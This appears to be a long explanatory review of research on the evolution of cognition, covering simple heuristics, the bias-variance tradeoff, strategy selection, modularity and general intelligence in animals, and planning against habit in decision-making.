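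The networks that evolved without a penalty for size are a poor guide to how much being larger helps. They ended up larger than the others in every world but gathered about the same amount of food. Mutations often added units and never directly deleted them, so networks could grow even if the extra units were useless.

### Starting in a stable world

In *Big Brains and Changing Environments*, Heesom-Green, Shock and Nitschke (2026) examined the order of events that Fristoe and colleagues had tried to reconstruct for birds. Some populations of networks had four seasons from the start. Others spent 200 generations without seasons and then moved straight to four. A third group changed gradually, spending 100 generations with no seasons, 100 with two and 100 with three before reaching four. Evolution lasted 1,100 generations, again with 20 runs per condition, and the same formula made larger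 networks lose more energy.

These networks had more need to learn because they met different colors in each of ten trials. They learned while foraging by strengthening a connection between two active units after a better-than-average reward and weakening it after a worse one. In predictable worlds, each season kept its colors throughout a trial, while in unpredictable worlds the colors changed at random with every new season, so what a network had learned could become wrong.

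Networks that started in a stable world shrank after moving to a changing one, but they generally stayed larger than networks that had always been in a changing one. The exception was networks moved gradually to predictable seasons, which showed no significant difference in size. Starting in a stable world made no significant difference to foraging when changes were predictable. When changes were unpredictable, networks that had started in a stable world gathered more food, whether the move was sudden or gradual.

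This resembles the account in which large brains evolve elsewhere and then help animals colonize variable places. However, the stable world hardly enlarged the networks. The rank correlation between network size and generation there was statistically significant but only 0.037. In changing worlds the correlation was negative, so the difference between the worlds came mainly from networks shrinking in the changing ones.

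The experiment also doesn't establish that size caused the better foraging. Networks that began in a stable world had an easier first task, which may have helped them evolve good connections and learning rates before conditions became harder. The simulations in which learning had to be protected for 10,000 generations before it became useful show how much a starting point can matter. Heesom-Green and colleagues also measured foraging before subtracting the energy lost to size, so the larger networks gathered more food but were not necessarily fitter.

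Researchers could compare networks of equal size but different histories to separate the effect of size from the effect of an easy start. They could also count the steps each network needs to recover after the colors change, which would measure flexibility more directly than counting its connections.

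## When does a simple rule do better than a more general method?

A small brain or network can outcompete a larger one because it uses less energy. But a simple rule can do better even when computation takes no energy or time, because a method that uses more information sometimes makes worse predictions.

Todd and Gigerenzer (2000), in *Précis of Simple heuristics that make us smart*, give the example of a doctor who must decide whether a heart attack patient is at high risk. Leo Breiman and colleagues designed a decision tree with at most three questions. If the patient's systolic blood pressure has fallen below 91, the risk is high. If not, a patient younger than 62.5 is at low risk, and an older one is at high risk only if the heart is beating abnormally fast. The tree uses only a few of the measurements a hospital takes, yet it classified patients more accurately than some complex statistical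 methods. It is easy to use, though building such a tree can take a lot of computation.

### The adaptive toolbox

Todd and Gigerenzer argue that people make many decisions with heuristics like this one, and they call the mind's collection of them the adaptive toolbox. Each heuristic has three parts:

- A **search rule** sets the order in which to look up information or options.
- A **stopping rule** ends the search.
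- A **decision rule** turns the results into a choice.

"Search" here usually means looking up facts about the options, which is different from internal search.

Heuristics can share parts. Take-the-best, take-the-last and Minimalist all stop at the first cue that distinguishes two options and choose the option it favors. They differ only in the order in which they check cues. Take-the-best starts with the most reliable cue, take-the-last starts with the cue that settled the previous decision, and Minimalist picks cues at random. Todd and Gigerenzer think evolution probably assembled new heuristics from the parts of old ones.

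People seem to use some very simple heuristics, such as choosing an option they recognize over one they don't. When participants judged which of two cities was larger and knew only one of them, at least 90% of their choices followed this rule. The figure was still 92% after they had learned facts suggesting that the cities they recognized were small. The evidence is weaker for heuristics that involve looking up several cues. Some participants used them, especially under time pressure, but many seemed to use more complex strategies or behaved in ways that were hard to classify.

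### Take-the-best on a small example

Take-the-best ranks cues by validity, which is the share of past comparisons that a cue got right. Comparisons in which both options had the same value on the cue don't count. If a cue was right *R* times and wrong *W* times,

validity = *R* / (*R* + *W*).

Suppose someone wants to know which of two cities, X and Y, has more inhabitants, and has learned these (invented) validities from other cities.

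| Cue | Right | Wrong | Validity | City X | City Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State capital | 9 | 1 | 0.90 | No | No |
| Professional soccer team | 17 | 3 | 0.85 | Yes | No |
| Exposition site | 15 | 5 | 0.75 | No | Yes |
| University | 14 | 6 | 0.70 | No | Yes |

Neither city is a state capital, so take-the-best moves on to the next cue. Only X has a soccer team, so it picks X without checking the last two cues. Another heuristic, tallying, counts the cues favoring each city and picks Y by two to one.

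The better answer depends on how much each cue contributes. If the right weights for the four cues are 8, 4, 2 and 1, X scores 4 and Y scores 3. Each of these weights is larger than all the later ones put together, so take-the-best always agrees with the full weighted sum. If the right weights are 4, 3, 3 and 2, X scores 3 and Y scores 5, so take-the-best is wrong to pick X. Todd and Gigerenzer use the term ecological rationality for this kind of fit between a heuristic and the structure of its environment.

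### Fitting known cases and predicting new ones

Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein (1999) compared take-the-best with multiple regression, a standard statistical method that gives every cue a weight and allows for overlap between cues. They used each method to pick which of two items had the higher value in 20 real datasets, on subjects such as house prices, school dropout rates and how long mammals sleep. Todd and Gigerenzer report the averages.

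| Method | Cues used | Correct on known cases | Correct on new cases | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimalist | 2.2 | 69% | 65% | 4 |
| Take-the-best | 2.4 | 75% | 71% | 4 |
| Tallying | 7.7 | 73% | 69% | 4 |
| Multiple regression | 7.7 | 77% | 68% | 9 |

Regression was best at fitting the cases used to set its weights, but it lost more than twice as much accuracy as the other methods on new cases. On those, take-the-best was three percentage points more accurate than regression and used less than a third of the cues.

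The heuristics' margin over regression is small, and Todd and Gigerenzer write that the heuristics did only "nearly as well" as more sophisticated Bayesian methods. The new cases also came from the same datasets as the known ones, so the comparison tested prediction only in a familiar environment. Todd and Gigerenzer expect simple heuristics to keep working through some change because the most important cues tend to stay informative, but they acknowledge that they had not tested this in environments that keep changing.

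### Bias and variance

Regression's larger drop is an example of overfitting, which happens when a method treats accidents in its data as if they were real patterns. Statisticians explain it by splitting a method's expected squared error on new cases into two parts, apart from noise that no method can predict:

error = squared bias + variance.

Bias is the error that would remain after averaging a method's predictions over many samples of data. Variance is how much its predictions change from one sample to another. A rigid rule tends to have high bias because it can't represent every pattern, and a flexible method tends to have high variance because each new sample changes it.

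Suppose a simple rule has a squared bias of 4 and a variance of 1, so its error is 5. A flexible method has no bias and a variance of 60/*n* after *n* observations. With 6 observations, the flexible method's error is 10, so the rule does better. They tie at 12 observations, and with 60 the flexible method's error is 1. The rule's variance would normally shrink too, but if it were 12/*n*, the tie would still come at 12 observations.

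Real data show the same reversal. Parpart, Jones and Love (2018), in *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors*, reanalyzed one of the 20 datasets, where the task was to say which of two houses had sold for more. They randomly split the 231 possible pairs of 22 houses into training and test sets 1,000 times. Take-the-best predicted better than regression when both methods learned from 20 pairs, but worse when they learned from 100.

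Gigerenzer and the cognitive scientist Henry Brighton think researchers worry too much about bias and too little about variance. Brighton and Gigerenzer (2015) discuss a rule that classes customers as inactive if they have bought nothing for nine months. The rule is probably quite biased, but it has only one number to estimate. In *Homo heuristicus and the Bias–Variance Dilemma* (2012), they reject the traditional view that heuristics are second-best solutions that trade accuracy for less effort.

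For an animal, *n* is the number of relevant experiences it has had. A short life or rapid change keeps *n* low, which should favor simple rules over flexible ones, even among animals that learn.

Todd and Gigerenzer describe a comparison of rules that a parent bird might use to decide which chick to feed. Rules that used a single cue, such as hunger or weight, led to more total growth than rules that combined all the information to predict the best course of action. They attribute this to errors that build up the further ahead a rule predicts.

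### Is ignoring information ever best?

Parpart and colleagues accept that heuristics can beat regression, but deny that ignoring information is the reason. Their argument uses Bayesian inference, which combines data with a prior, or what one expected before seeing the data. The stronger the prior, the more data it takes to change the conclusion.

They start from a method called ridge regression, which chooses the cue weights that minimize

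total squared prediction error + *θ* × (sum of the squared weights).

If *θ* is zero, this is ordinary regression. Raising *θ* pulls the weights toward zero, which is mathematically the same as having a stronger prior that the weights are small. Parpart and colleagues also assume that the decision-maker already knows which direction each cue points in. As the prior becomes infinitely strong, all the weights shrink toward zero but become equal relative to one another. Only their relative size matters when choosing between two options (weights of 0.001 and 0.001 give the same answer as 1 and 1), so the method becomes tallying at the limit.

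The second model has a prior that suppresses information about how cues overlap, such as the fact that houses with more bedrooms tend to have more living space. When the prior suppresses this information completely, each cue's weight depends only on its own validity. If the model then follows whichever cue gives the strongest signal, it becomes take-the-best.

Ordinary regression and the heuristics are thus two ends of a range, and priors of intermediate strength predicted best in all 20 datasets. For the tallying model, this was true whether it learned from 10, 20 or 115 comparisons. Unlike in earlier tests, ordinary regression also beat tallying in these simulations, which Parpart and colleagues attribute to regression no longer being able to get a cue's direction wrong. They conclude that heuristics do well because they act as strong priors that roughly match the real environment.

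This result weakens the claim that less information is better, but a decision-maker still needs a source for a suitable prior. In the simulations, the best prior strength could be found by comparing how well each version predicted the test cases. An animal can't run that test in advance. Selection could supply a good prior if past generations faced similar conditions, but the inherited prior could be badly wrong in a new environment.

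Parpart and colleagues also leave open whether a brain could carry out the intermediate calculations. If it couldn't, heuristics would be efficient approximations to them. But take-the-best might match people's choices only because it resembles what they really do, if their brains can manage the full calculations. *The ABC of heuristics* (2026) explores a way to combine the two ideas by doing Bayesian inference with simple summaries of the data instead of the full data. Participants used the timing of activations to work out which components of a system caused others to activate. A model that used simple counts matched their judgments at least as well as a full Bayesian model and earlier heuristic models did.

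### Counting the cost of computation

A method that predicts slightly better may not be worth the extra time. Lieder and Griffiths (2017), in *Strategy Selection as Rational Metareasoning*, call a strategy resource-rational if it makes the best use of limited time and mental resources. They measure a strategy's value on a particular problem as

value of computation = expected benefit of the resulting choice − (value of time × expected time taken).

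Take-the-best was right about 71% of the time and used 2.4 cues on average. Suppose a well-tuned Bayesian method is right 74% of the time but uses all 7.7 cues. If a correct choice is worth 1 and each cue costs *k* to look up, take-the-best is better when

0.71 − 2.4*k* > 0.74 − 7.7*k*,

or when *k* is greater than about 0.006. Looking up a cue only has to cost more than 0.6% of what a correct choice is worth for the less accurate method to be the better one.

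The formula counts only the resources used in running each method, because it assumes that the decision-maker already has both. Natural selection also acts on the resources needed to build and maintain the nervous system that the Bayesian method requires, since a mutant without the more elaborate system would save them.

Todd and Gigerenzer object to theories in which the mind calculates the best moment to stop thinking. They argue that this calculation can take even more knowledge and computation than solving the original problem with no limits. Lieder and Griffiths acknowledge that a full cost-benefit analysis of the available strategies would usually take longer than running the most accurate one, and that reasoning about how to reason could go on forever. They propose that people learn from experience to estimate the value of each strategy quickly.

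### How does a mind choose its tool?

A set of heuristics is useful only if something selects the right one, and in 2000 Todd and Gigerenzer said they had not yet addressed how this happens. They noted that part of the problem disappears if each heuristic suits only certain tasks. The noisy miner, a bird, uses movement-based rules to hunt insects and other invertebrates, which are hidden and mobile, but uses spatial memory to find nectar, since flowers stay in one place. The type of food could be enough to determine the strategy in this case, but often several strategies fit the same task.

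One solution is to learn which strategy works best on average. Rieskamp and Otto (2006), in *SSL*, proposed that people have an expectation of how well each strategy will do, update it after each result, and choose strategies in proportion to these expectations. If the expectations for two strategies are 30 and 10, a person uses the first one three times out of four. *The importance of learning when making inferences* applies the theory to two earlier experiments. In one, people had to learn which strategy would succeed. In the other, they adapted slowly when the environment changed, which the theory can also explain.

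Lieder and Griffiths (2015) point out in *When to use which heuristic* that this kind of learning works when the problems are all of one type, but can't explain how people switch strategies from one problem to the next. They propose a domain-general selector that uses features of the problem, such as its size, to predict each strategy's benefit and how long it will take. The selector usually picks the strategy with the highest predicted value, but sometimes tries one whose performance is still uncertain.

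Their 2017 paper tested the two ideas by teaching 100 people two ways to sort a list of numbers. Cocktail sort is fast for lists that are short or nearly in order, but very slow for long lists in nearly reverse order. Merge sort is better for those, even though each of its comparisons took people about six times as long. Participants practiced on 11 lists of up to 32 numbers and then chose a method for each of several new lists, some as long as 64.

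Participants chose merge sort for 82% of the long, nearly reversed lists, but for only 30% of the long, nearly sorted ones and 27% of the short, nearly sorted ones. Someone who tracked only average success should have kept choosing cocktail sort, which had been faster for most of the practice lists. Overall, 83% of participants chose merge sort more often where it was better than where it was worse. The domain-general selector did so in 70.5% of simulations, while the models that learned only average success failed to show this pattern. A model that links strategies to types of problem showed it in 59% of simulations, but only when the researchers gave it categories tailored to the experiment.

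The same selector also reproduced an older finding about gambles. People focused more on the most likely outcome when they had only 15 seconds to choose, or when that outcome was much more likely than the rest. They changed their focus from problem to problem in a mixed sequence, even without feedback.

These results favor a selector that responds to the details of each problem, but they don't show that it would work in any domain without help. The researchers supplied the features, such as a list's length and how nearly sorted it was, and the model only had to learn which ones mattered. A mind facing an unfamiliar kind of problem would also have to discover which features to look at. The participants did better than the model, possibly because some of them reasoned about how the two methods work.

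If the selector account is right, a mind can consist mostly of heuristics and still contain some general-purpose optimization. The selector resembles internal search because it compares several candidates on a common scale before acting, but its candidates are ways of deciding rather than actions. The comparison also takes very little computation. Lieder and Griffiths suggest that a small neural network for each strategy could evaluate it within a fraction of a second. The account doesn't settle whether the strategies come from specialized mental modules.

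### Simple rules that misfire

An animal in a complicated environment may need only simple rules, as Herbert Simon argued with his example of an ant on a beach. *The evolution of decision rules in complex environments* (Fawcett, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2014) argues that selection can produce simple rules that exploit regularities in a varied world, and that the same rules can look irrational in an experiment that removes those regularities.

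They emphasize that conditions tend to persist. Suppose an animal has to survive 20 days before it can breed, and it can't tell whether there are few or many predators. Both situations are equally common. A bold animal spends more time feeding than a cautious one, so it does slightly better when there are few predators and much worse when there are many.

| Chance of survival | Bold | Cautious |
|---|---|---|
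| One day, few predators | 99% | 98% |
| One day, many predators | 60% | 80% |
| 20 days, predator numbers change at random each day | 1% | 10% |
| 20 days, predator numbers stay the same | 41% | 34% |

Caution gives the better average chance of surviving any single day, and it is the better policy if predator numbers change at random. But if they stay the same for all 20 days, almost every animal in a dangerous period dies whatever it does, so selection mainly favors what works in safe periods, which is the simple rule "be bold". A researcher who measured risk over one day would think a bold animal was too optimistic.

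Persistence could also explain why animals react to what they had before. Honeybees that have learned to expect a 50% sugar solution are more likely to abandon a 20% solution than bees that have only had the weaker one. In the wild, earlier conditions can indicate how conditions are likely to change, but the standard laboratory test removes that connection. Similarly, a dangerous but rich source of food can affect a well-fed animal's choice between two safer ones, because the animal could use the dangerous source if its reserves ran low. If the experimenter will not offer that source again, the animal's preferences look inconsistent.

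Fawcett and colleagues acknowledge that the same biases could have other explanations. An error may survive because it does little harm, or because the nervous system can't easily avoid it. Most models of this kind also describe only behavior, so they show which responses would succeed, but not whether a simple rule produces them. A bias that persisted despite long experience of an environment where it brought no benefit would be stronger evidence of a fixed rule, since a general method should eventually correct it.

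The explanation is testable. It predicts that many of the biases should be stronger in species that depend on patchy, short-lived food such as fruit and nectar than in grazing animals. Researchers have found contrast effects like the honeybees' in bumblebees, starlings and various mammals, but not in goldfish, toads, pond turtles, chickens or pigeons. Fawcett and colleagues also propose breeding fruit flies or nematodes under different patterns of change to see whether different biases evolve.

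## Does flexible behavior come from one general ability or many specialized ones?

The heuristics in the adaptive toolbox can share parts, and some of them apply to many kinds of problem. Many evolutionary psychologists think the mind is more specialized than that, a view known as massive modularity. They describe the mind as hundreds or thousands of modules, each evolved to solve one recurring problem, such as recognizing faces or detecting cheats. The philosopher Jerry Fodor, who popularized the term "module", thought that only perception, language and the control of action were likely to be modular, and that reasoning was not.

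### Could a purely general mind survive?

Cosmides and Tooby (1994) argue in *Origins of domain specificity* that specialized mechanisms usually work better because they don't have to compromise between tasks. Vervet monkeys, for example, have a different alarm call for each predator. They climb a tree to escape a leopard, dive into bushes to escape an eagle, and stand up and look into the grass for a snake. A single call for "danger" would be less useful because the listeners wouldn't know how to respond.

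They also make the stronger claim that a mind with only general mechanisms could not have kept human ancestors alive. One reason is that learning by trial and error requires a measure of error, and no single measure matches fitness in every domain. Having sex with her brother reduces a woman's fitness, but so can refusing to help him. If she learned to avoid sex with him and applied that lesson to helping him, she would make a mistake.

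Another reason is that some of the necessary facts can't be observed in one lifetime. The biologist W. D. Hamilton showed in 1964 that selection favors helping a relative when

cost to the helper < relatedness × benefit to the relative.

Full siblings have a relatedness of one half, so if helping her brother lowers a woman's fitness by 1 unit, selection favors helping only if it raises his by more than 2. She can't see these effects on later generations, and her family is a poor guide because selection should lead her brother to press for help whenever he gains more than 0.5 units, and their mother to encourage it whenever he gains more than 1.

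Cosmides and Tooby's remaining reason is combinatorial explosion. A mechanism without information about what is relevant has to consider every option. Ten possible actions at each of six steps make a million plans, too many to evaluate before a hungry lion attacks.

Samuels (1998), in *Evolutionary Psychology and the Massive Modularity Hypothesis*, replies that these arguments rule out a blank slate, but not a general mechanism that inherits specialized knowledge. He calls this the library model, in which the same reasoning system consults different inherited "books" about people, objects or animals. The system could inherit different standards of error for sex and for helping, as well as information that fits Hamilton's rule. Inherited knowledge would also limit the search. If it left only two actions at each step in the example above, only 64 plans would remain.

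This reply counters the claim that general mechanisms are impossible. It also separates the choice of goals from the search for ways to achieve them, so an animal could inherit many specific goals and still use one method to pursue them all. But Samuels does not explain how the mind would quickly find the knowledge it needs under the library model. Cosmides and Tooby accept that some mechanisms may be general as long as specialized ones support them.

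The two views are hard to tell apart by experiment. In a standard test of whether people understand that others can hold false beliefs, a character hides a marble and someone else moves it while she is away. Four-year-olds can usually say where she will look for it. Samuels cites studies in which many autistic adolescents and adults found such tests difficult, even with IQs in the normal range, while people with Williams syndrome usually passed, despite average IQs in the 50s or 60s. Autism may impair a module that Williams syndrome spares, but damage to a specialized body of knowledge would produce the same results. People with Williams syndrome also failed harder false-belief tests, which could mean that their module was partly impaired or that those tests required more general reasoning.

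### Do different problems need different kinds of learning?

In *The Principle of Adaptive Specialization as It Applies to Learning and Memory*, Gallistel argues that animals' learning abilities are specialized because learning extracts information from experience, and different kinds of information require different calculations.

The desert ant *Cataglyphis bicolor* wanders in search of food and then runs almost straight back to its nest, without following a scent trail. When researchers moved ants to unfamiliar ground at the start of the return journey, the ants still ran in the right compass direction for about the right distance. Gallistel concludes that an ant keeps a running sum of its movements. An ant that has gone 30 meters east and 40 meters north can use this sum to work out that its nest is 50 meters away, roughly to the southwest, but the same calculation would not help with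 learning a language.

Honeybees use the sun as a compass, so they must allow for its movement across the sky. Fred Dyer and Jeffrey Dickinson raised bees indoors and let them forage only in the late afternoon, when they flew west toward the sun to reach a feeder. The researchers then let the bees out in the morning for the first time, under an overcast sky. Back in the hive, the bees indicated by dancing that the food lay directly away from the sun. This was roughly correct for a morning sun in the east, where these bees had never seen it. The bees seem to have inherited the knowledge that the sun is in the east in the morning and the west in the afternoon, and to have used experience to fit it to their surroundings.

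Both examples are good evidence that some learning is specialized. Conditioning, in which animals learn what predicts food or a shock, is the harder case because psychologists have often treated it as a general process. Gallistel thinks it also solves a specific problem, that of working out how much each signal contributes to the rate of an event.

Suppose a rat spends 100 minutes in a box and a tone sounds for 20 of them. Food arrives ten times, always during the tone. The rate of food is 0.1 per minute in the box and 0.5 per minute during the tone, but the rat is also in the box whenever it hears the tone. In the model that Gallistel developed with John Gibbon, the animal separates the two influences by solving

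box + 0.2 × tone = 0.1

box + tone = 0.5,

where "box" and "tone" are the rates of food that each would predict alone, and 0.2 is the share of time in the box when the tone is on. The solution is 0.5 for the tone and 0 for the box, so the rat should expect food only when it hears the tone.

This specialized calculation can be applied to many subjects. The equations would be the same if the signal were a smell and the event were a shock, so a mechanism that solves one mathematical problem can be useful for finding food, avoiding danger and much else. Gallistel also sees reason to hope that all kinds of learning store information in the same physical way, just as DNA stores instructions for very different body parts. If they do, specialized calculations could share a general memory.

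### How a general ability could become useful

In *The evolution of general intelligence*, Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik (2017) argue that general abilities could evolve alongside mechanisms that guide their use. They agree with Cosmides and Tooby that a general learner would struggle without guidance, but point out that this guidance can come from inheritance, experience or other animals.

| Problem for a general learner | Inherited guidance | Guidance from experience or others |
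|---|---|---|
| What to notice | Hungry animals notice small red objects, which may be berries | Young animals follow their mother or her gaze |
| What to do about it | Snakes become frightening more easily than flowers | Young animals copy how others extract food |
| How to act in time | Reflexes and evolved heuristics | Practice makes a skill automatic |
| Which outcome to pursue | An inborn template of a safe burrow | Animals copy the goals of successful individuals |

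This guidance does not have to specify every step from stimulus to response. A preference for watching others, for example, can help an animal learn about almost any food.

Practice also makes modules harder to recognize. Burkart and colleagues call specialized abilities "primary modules" if they develop reliably in every member of a species, and call learned skills "secondary modules" once they have become fast and automatic. Solving algebraic equations can become automatic, but nobody thinks humans evolved a module for algebra. Chimpanzees from communities that use tools automatically see a stick as a possible tool, while genetically indistinguishable chimpanzees from other communities do not. Speed and lack of effort are therefore poor evidence that an ability is inherited. Differences in skills between genetically similar populations are better evidence of a general ability to learn.

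But learning from others cannot explain how anyone first solved a new problem. Chiappe and MacDonald argued in 2005 that animals and people need general mechanisms for problems that no module fits. They proposed that these mechanisms combine information from several modules and use working memory and analogy to find a solution. Koenigshofer objects that Chiappe and MacDonald avoid the paradox of how selection could favor a mechanism for situations that have never occurred.

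### Did an unstable climate favor versatility?

In 1998, the paleoanthropologist Richard Potts proposed that human ancestors faced such unpredictable habitats that selection favored versatility itself. Under this variability selection hypothesis, no particular new problem had to recur for versatility to be favored, as long as new problems kept arising.

*Is the Answer Really Blowing in the Wind?* (Schermbrucker, 2014), a thesis that argues against Potts's hypothesis, explains how he distinguished it from ordinary plasticity. A plastic animal has a suitable response for each of several familiar conditions. Potts meant mechanisms not tied to any particular range of conditions, and he thought the larger brains of Pleistocene humans were an example.

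Suppose a plastic design leaves 1.1 offspring per individual in forest or grassland but only 0.5 in any new habitat, while a versatile design leaves 1 everywhere. Everyone in a generation lives in the same habitat. After 50 generations of forest and grassland, the ratio of versatile to plastic individuals will have fallen by a factor of about 117. Each generation in a new habitat doubles the ratio, so restoring it takes about seven such generations. The versatile design therefore outcompetes the plastic one in the long run only if new habitats make up more than about 12% of generations. Even then, it could disappear during a long stretch of familiar habitats, particularly in a small population.

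Evidence of frequent climate change is therefore not enough to show that selection favored versatility. Potts cites repeated shifts between moist forest and cold, dry steppe in Asia and eastern Europe during the past million years. If these were the only changes, a plastic animal with one response for forest and another for steppe could do better than a versatile one. Potts's argument depends on the claim that each shift brought a different combination of food, competitors, predators and parasites.

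Schermbrucker accepts that hominin brain size correlates strikingly with periods of unstable climate, but argues that the instability did not much affect the evolution of many other species. He thinks stable social pressures could explain human cognition better, since people may have had to cooperate and detect cheats whatever the climate. Flinn (2005) also objects to climate-based explanations because many other species endured the same fluctuations without evolving humans' extraordinary cognitive abilities.

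These objections show that an unstable climate was not sufficient, but it could still have mattered alongside another factor, such as social life or a diet that could support a large brain. The correlation with brain size is weak evidence either way, because it comes from one group of related species and many other things changed over the same period. Schermbrucker also argues that combinations of modules and accumulated cultural knowledge could together produce flexible behavior. If so, even clear evidence that selection favored versatility would not show that it favored a general mechanism.

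### Do abilities go together in animals?

If animals had only independent modules, success at one task should not predict success at another. But people who do well on one kind of cognitive test tend to do well on others, and a single statistical factor, called *g*, typically explains about 40% of the variation in test performance. Burkart and colleagues conclude that studies of rodents and primates are consistent with general intelligence in animals. They warn, however, that finding *g* is not enough to show this, because it may not reflect reasoning and flexibility. Rodent studies increasingly meet their further criteria, but researchers have done much less of this work in primates and birds.

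Some critics deny that positive correlations between test scores are evidence of a general ability. About a century ago, the psychologist Godfrey Thomson proposed instead that each test draws on many small abilities and that different tests share some of them. Suppose there are 20 independent abilities of equal importance, and each test uses a random ten. Two tests will share five on average, so the average correlation will be 0.5 even though no ability is general. Abilities might also start out independent and strengthen each other as an individual develops, a possibility that Burkart and colleagues discuss. For example, a better memory might help an individual learn to use tools, which might then give it more to remember.

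Comparisons between species have a different problem, which is that a few exceptional lineages can have a large influence on the result. *Brains, innovations, tools and cultural transmission* describes how Simon Reader and Kevin Laland counted published reports of innovation, tool use and social learning in primates. Species with many reports of one tended to have many reports of the others. But chimpanzees, bonobos, orangutans and capuchins accounted for 96% of the tool-use cases. Even after a correction for how much researchers had studied each group, their rates were two to five standard deviations above the primate average.

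Reader, Yfke Hager and Laland extended this work in 2011 to 62 primate species and added reports of deception and of extracting hidden food. All five measures were positively correlated, and the researchers concluded that high general intelligence had evolved at least four times. This is evidence against modules that evolve independently, but separate modules could still have evolved together, for instance because the same way of life made all of them useful. A correlation across species also doesn't show that, within a species, the individuals who are best at one task are best at the others.

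Birds that store food are a standard example of specialization because they must later find many hidden items. Burkart and colleagues cite work suggesting that selection can give such species a strong spatial memory without improving their other abilities. Euan Macphail and Johan Bolhuis disputed this interpretation in 2001, arguing that storing and non-storing species did not differ consistently in laboratory tests of spatial memory, and that the same general processes of learning and memory could explain the results in both. Even a consistent difference would not show whether storing birds had a different kind of memory or more of the usual kind.

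### Is behavioral flexibility one trait?

Researchers measure behavioral flexibility by counting how often a species does something new in the wild, giving an animal a puzzle box, or running a reversal test, which measures how quickly an animal changes its choice when the rewarded option changes. These measures could all reflect one ability, but each also depends on other things. *Social inhibition and behavioural flexibility when the context changes*, a comparison of six primate species, notes that persistence and ordinary learning may be enough to solve a new problem. When conditions change, an animal may instead need inhibition, the ability to hold back a response that used to work. Persistence could therefore help an animal open a puzzle box but slow it down in a reversal test.

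Two animals with the same reversal score can differ in what makes them flexible. Suppose one bird abandons an option after two failures, then has a one-in-ten chance per trial of trying the alternative. It takes an average of 12 trials to switch. A second bird persists through ten failures, then has a one-in-two chance per trial of trying the alternative, so it also takes 12 trials on average. Making the alternative more obvious would help the first bird much more than the second. The reversal score alone would not show this difference, so a weak correlation between a reversal test and a puzzle box does not mean that either test is useless.

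Training is a stronger test than correlation because researchers change one measure and then look for effects on another. Corina Logan and colleagues trained great-tailed grackles by repeatedly swapping which of two colored tubes contained food. The birds became faster at switching, and the effect carried over to a puzzle box. They were quicker than birds without this training to try a new way into the box when the old way stopped working, and they found more of the ways in.

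It may have improved something narrower than a fully general ability, because both tasks rewarded birds for giving up an action that no longer worked. An animal can relearn faster without working out that the colors will keep swapping, as with the larger-brained guppies. A reversal test does not require planning either, since the simple learner in the two-food example would make only one mistake after each swap.

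## When does planning ahead pay more than acting on habit?

A bird that learns to abandon an unrewarded tube only needs to keep a score for each tube color. Internal search requires the animal to work out where an action would lead before it acts. Researchers call the first method model-free control. It stores a value for each action in each situation and adjusts that value after experience. The second, model-based control, calculates values when they are needed, using a model of what each action leads to.

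Suppose a hungry rat presses a lever that delivers a food pellet nine times in ten, then goes to a tray to eat it. A model-based rat calculates

value of pressing = chance of a pellet × value of a pellet.

If a pellet is worth 1 and pressing a lever yields one 90% of the time, a rat that plans ahead calculates that pressing is worth 0.9. A model-free rat can learn the same value through practice, but it stores only the number. If the rat then eats so many pellets that another is worth only 0.1, the calculated value drops to 0.09 at once, while the stored value stays at 0.9 until the rat presses the lever again and finds the pellet less rewarding.

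Psychologists use this difference as a test. They train rats to press a lever for food, then devalue the food by letting the rats fill up on it or by pairing it with illness. They then count lever presses without giving any food, so the rats cannot learn the new value by pressing. Moderately trained rats press much less than before. Rats trained extensively on one lever and one food keep pressing, which psychologists call a habit.

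### Which method should control behavior?

Daw, Niv and Dayan proposed in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (2005) that the brain runs both planning and habit, and acts on whichever has the more certain estimate of an action's value. Uncertainty here means not knowing the action's true value. A rat that knows a lever delivers a pellet exactly half the time is not uncertain in this sense, although it can't predict whether the next press will deliver one.

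The two methods make mistakes for different reasons. Model-free control learns slowly from experience because it updates the value of each step from the stored value of the next. New information about the food therefore affects the first action only after the animal has repeated the sequence. Model-based control can apply the same information to every step immediately. But a brain can't explore every branch of a large decision tree, so Daw and colleagues assumed that each step of search adds some error. They also assumed that the world might change, which makes old experience less relevant and keeps both methods from becoming fully certain.

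Their simulations reproduced the main pattern in the rat experiments.

| Behavior | Effect of devaluing the food | More certain method in the simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Lever press, moderate training | Large drop | Model-based |
| Lever press, extensive training, one action and one food | Little change | Model-free |
| Lever press or chain pull, extensive training, two actions and two foods | Large drop | Model-based |
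| Going to the food tray, extensive training | Drop | Model-based |

Model-based control was more certain early on, when the simulated rat had little experience. With one lever, practice eventually made the stored value more reliable than a search. With two actions and two foods, the same amount of practice was spread over more situations, and the stored values never became as reliable as a search. Going to the tray is the last step before the food, so evaluating it takes less search and adds less error.

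Studies of rats with brain damage support the idea of two systems. Rats with damage to the dorsolateral striatum remain sensitive to devaluation even after extensive training, while rats with damage to part of the prefrontal cortex are insensitive even after only moderate training. The evidence about the food tray is weaker, because the effect was significant only when the researchers pooled several groups of rats. Daw and colleagues also aimed to match only the direction of the results, not their size.

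The simulated rat had only a handful of situations to learn about, so its model was easy to estimate. This may explain why planning helped it when data were scarce, even though scarce data have been found to favor simple rules over flexible methods. An animal that had to learn a large model from the same few experiences could lose the advantage of planning.

### A popular task that barely rewards planning

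Most research on how people combine the two methods uses a game called the two-step task. In one version, a player picks one of two spaceships. One flies to a red planet 70% of the time and to a purple planet otherwise, and the other does the reverse. On each planet, the player picks one of two aliens. Each alien's chance of giving a reward drifts slowly between 25% and 75%.

Suppose the ship that usually goes to the purple planet lands on the red one, and the player wins. Model-free control makes the player more likely to pick the same ship again. Model-based control favors the other ship, because it is more likely to reach the red planet. Players' choices show a mixture of the two.

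Kool, Cushman and Gershman (2016), in *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?*, simulated players of a game who gave model-based control, or planning ahead, a weight anywhere from 0 to 1. The weight made almost no difference to how much they won, regardless of how fast they learned or how randomly they chose. Thomas Akam, Rui Costa and Peter Dayan had reached a similar conclusion. Kool and colleagues traced this lack of benefit to five features of the game and changed each one.

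| Original feature | Why planning gains little | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Chances of reward stay between 25% and 75% | The options are too similar | Wider range |
| The chances drift slowly | Stored values can keep up | Faster drift |
| Ships often miss their usual planet | A good plan often fails | Each ship always reaches the same planet |
| Two aliens on each planet | Both planets probably have a good option | One alien on each planet |
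| Each result is a win or nothing | One result carries little information | Points that match the option's current value |

No single change had much effect. All five together made the relationship between planning and reward about 230 times as strong.

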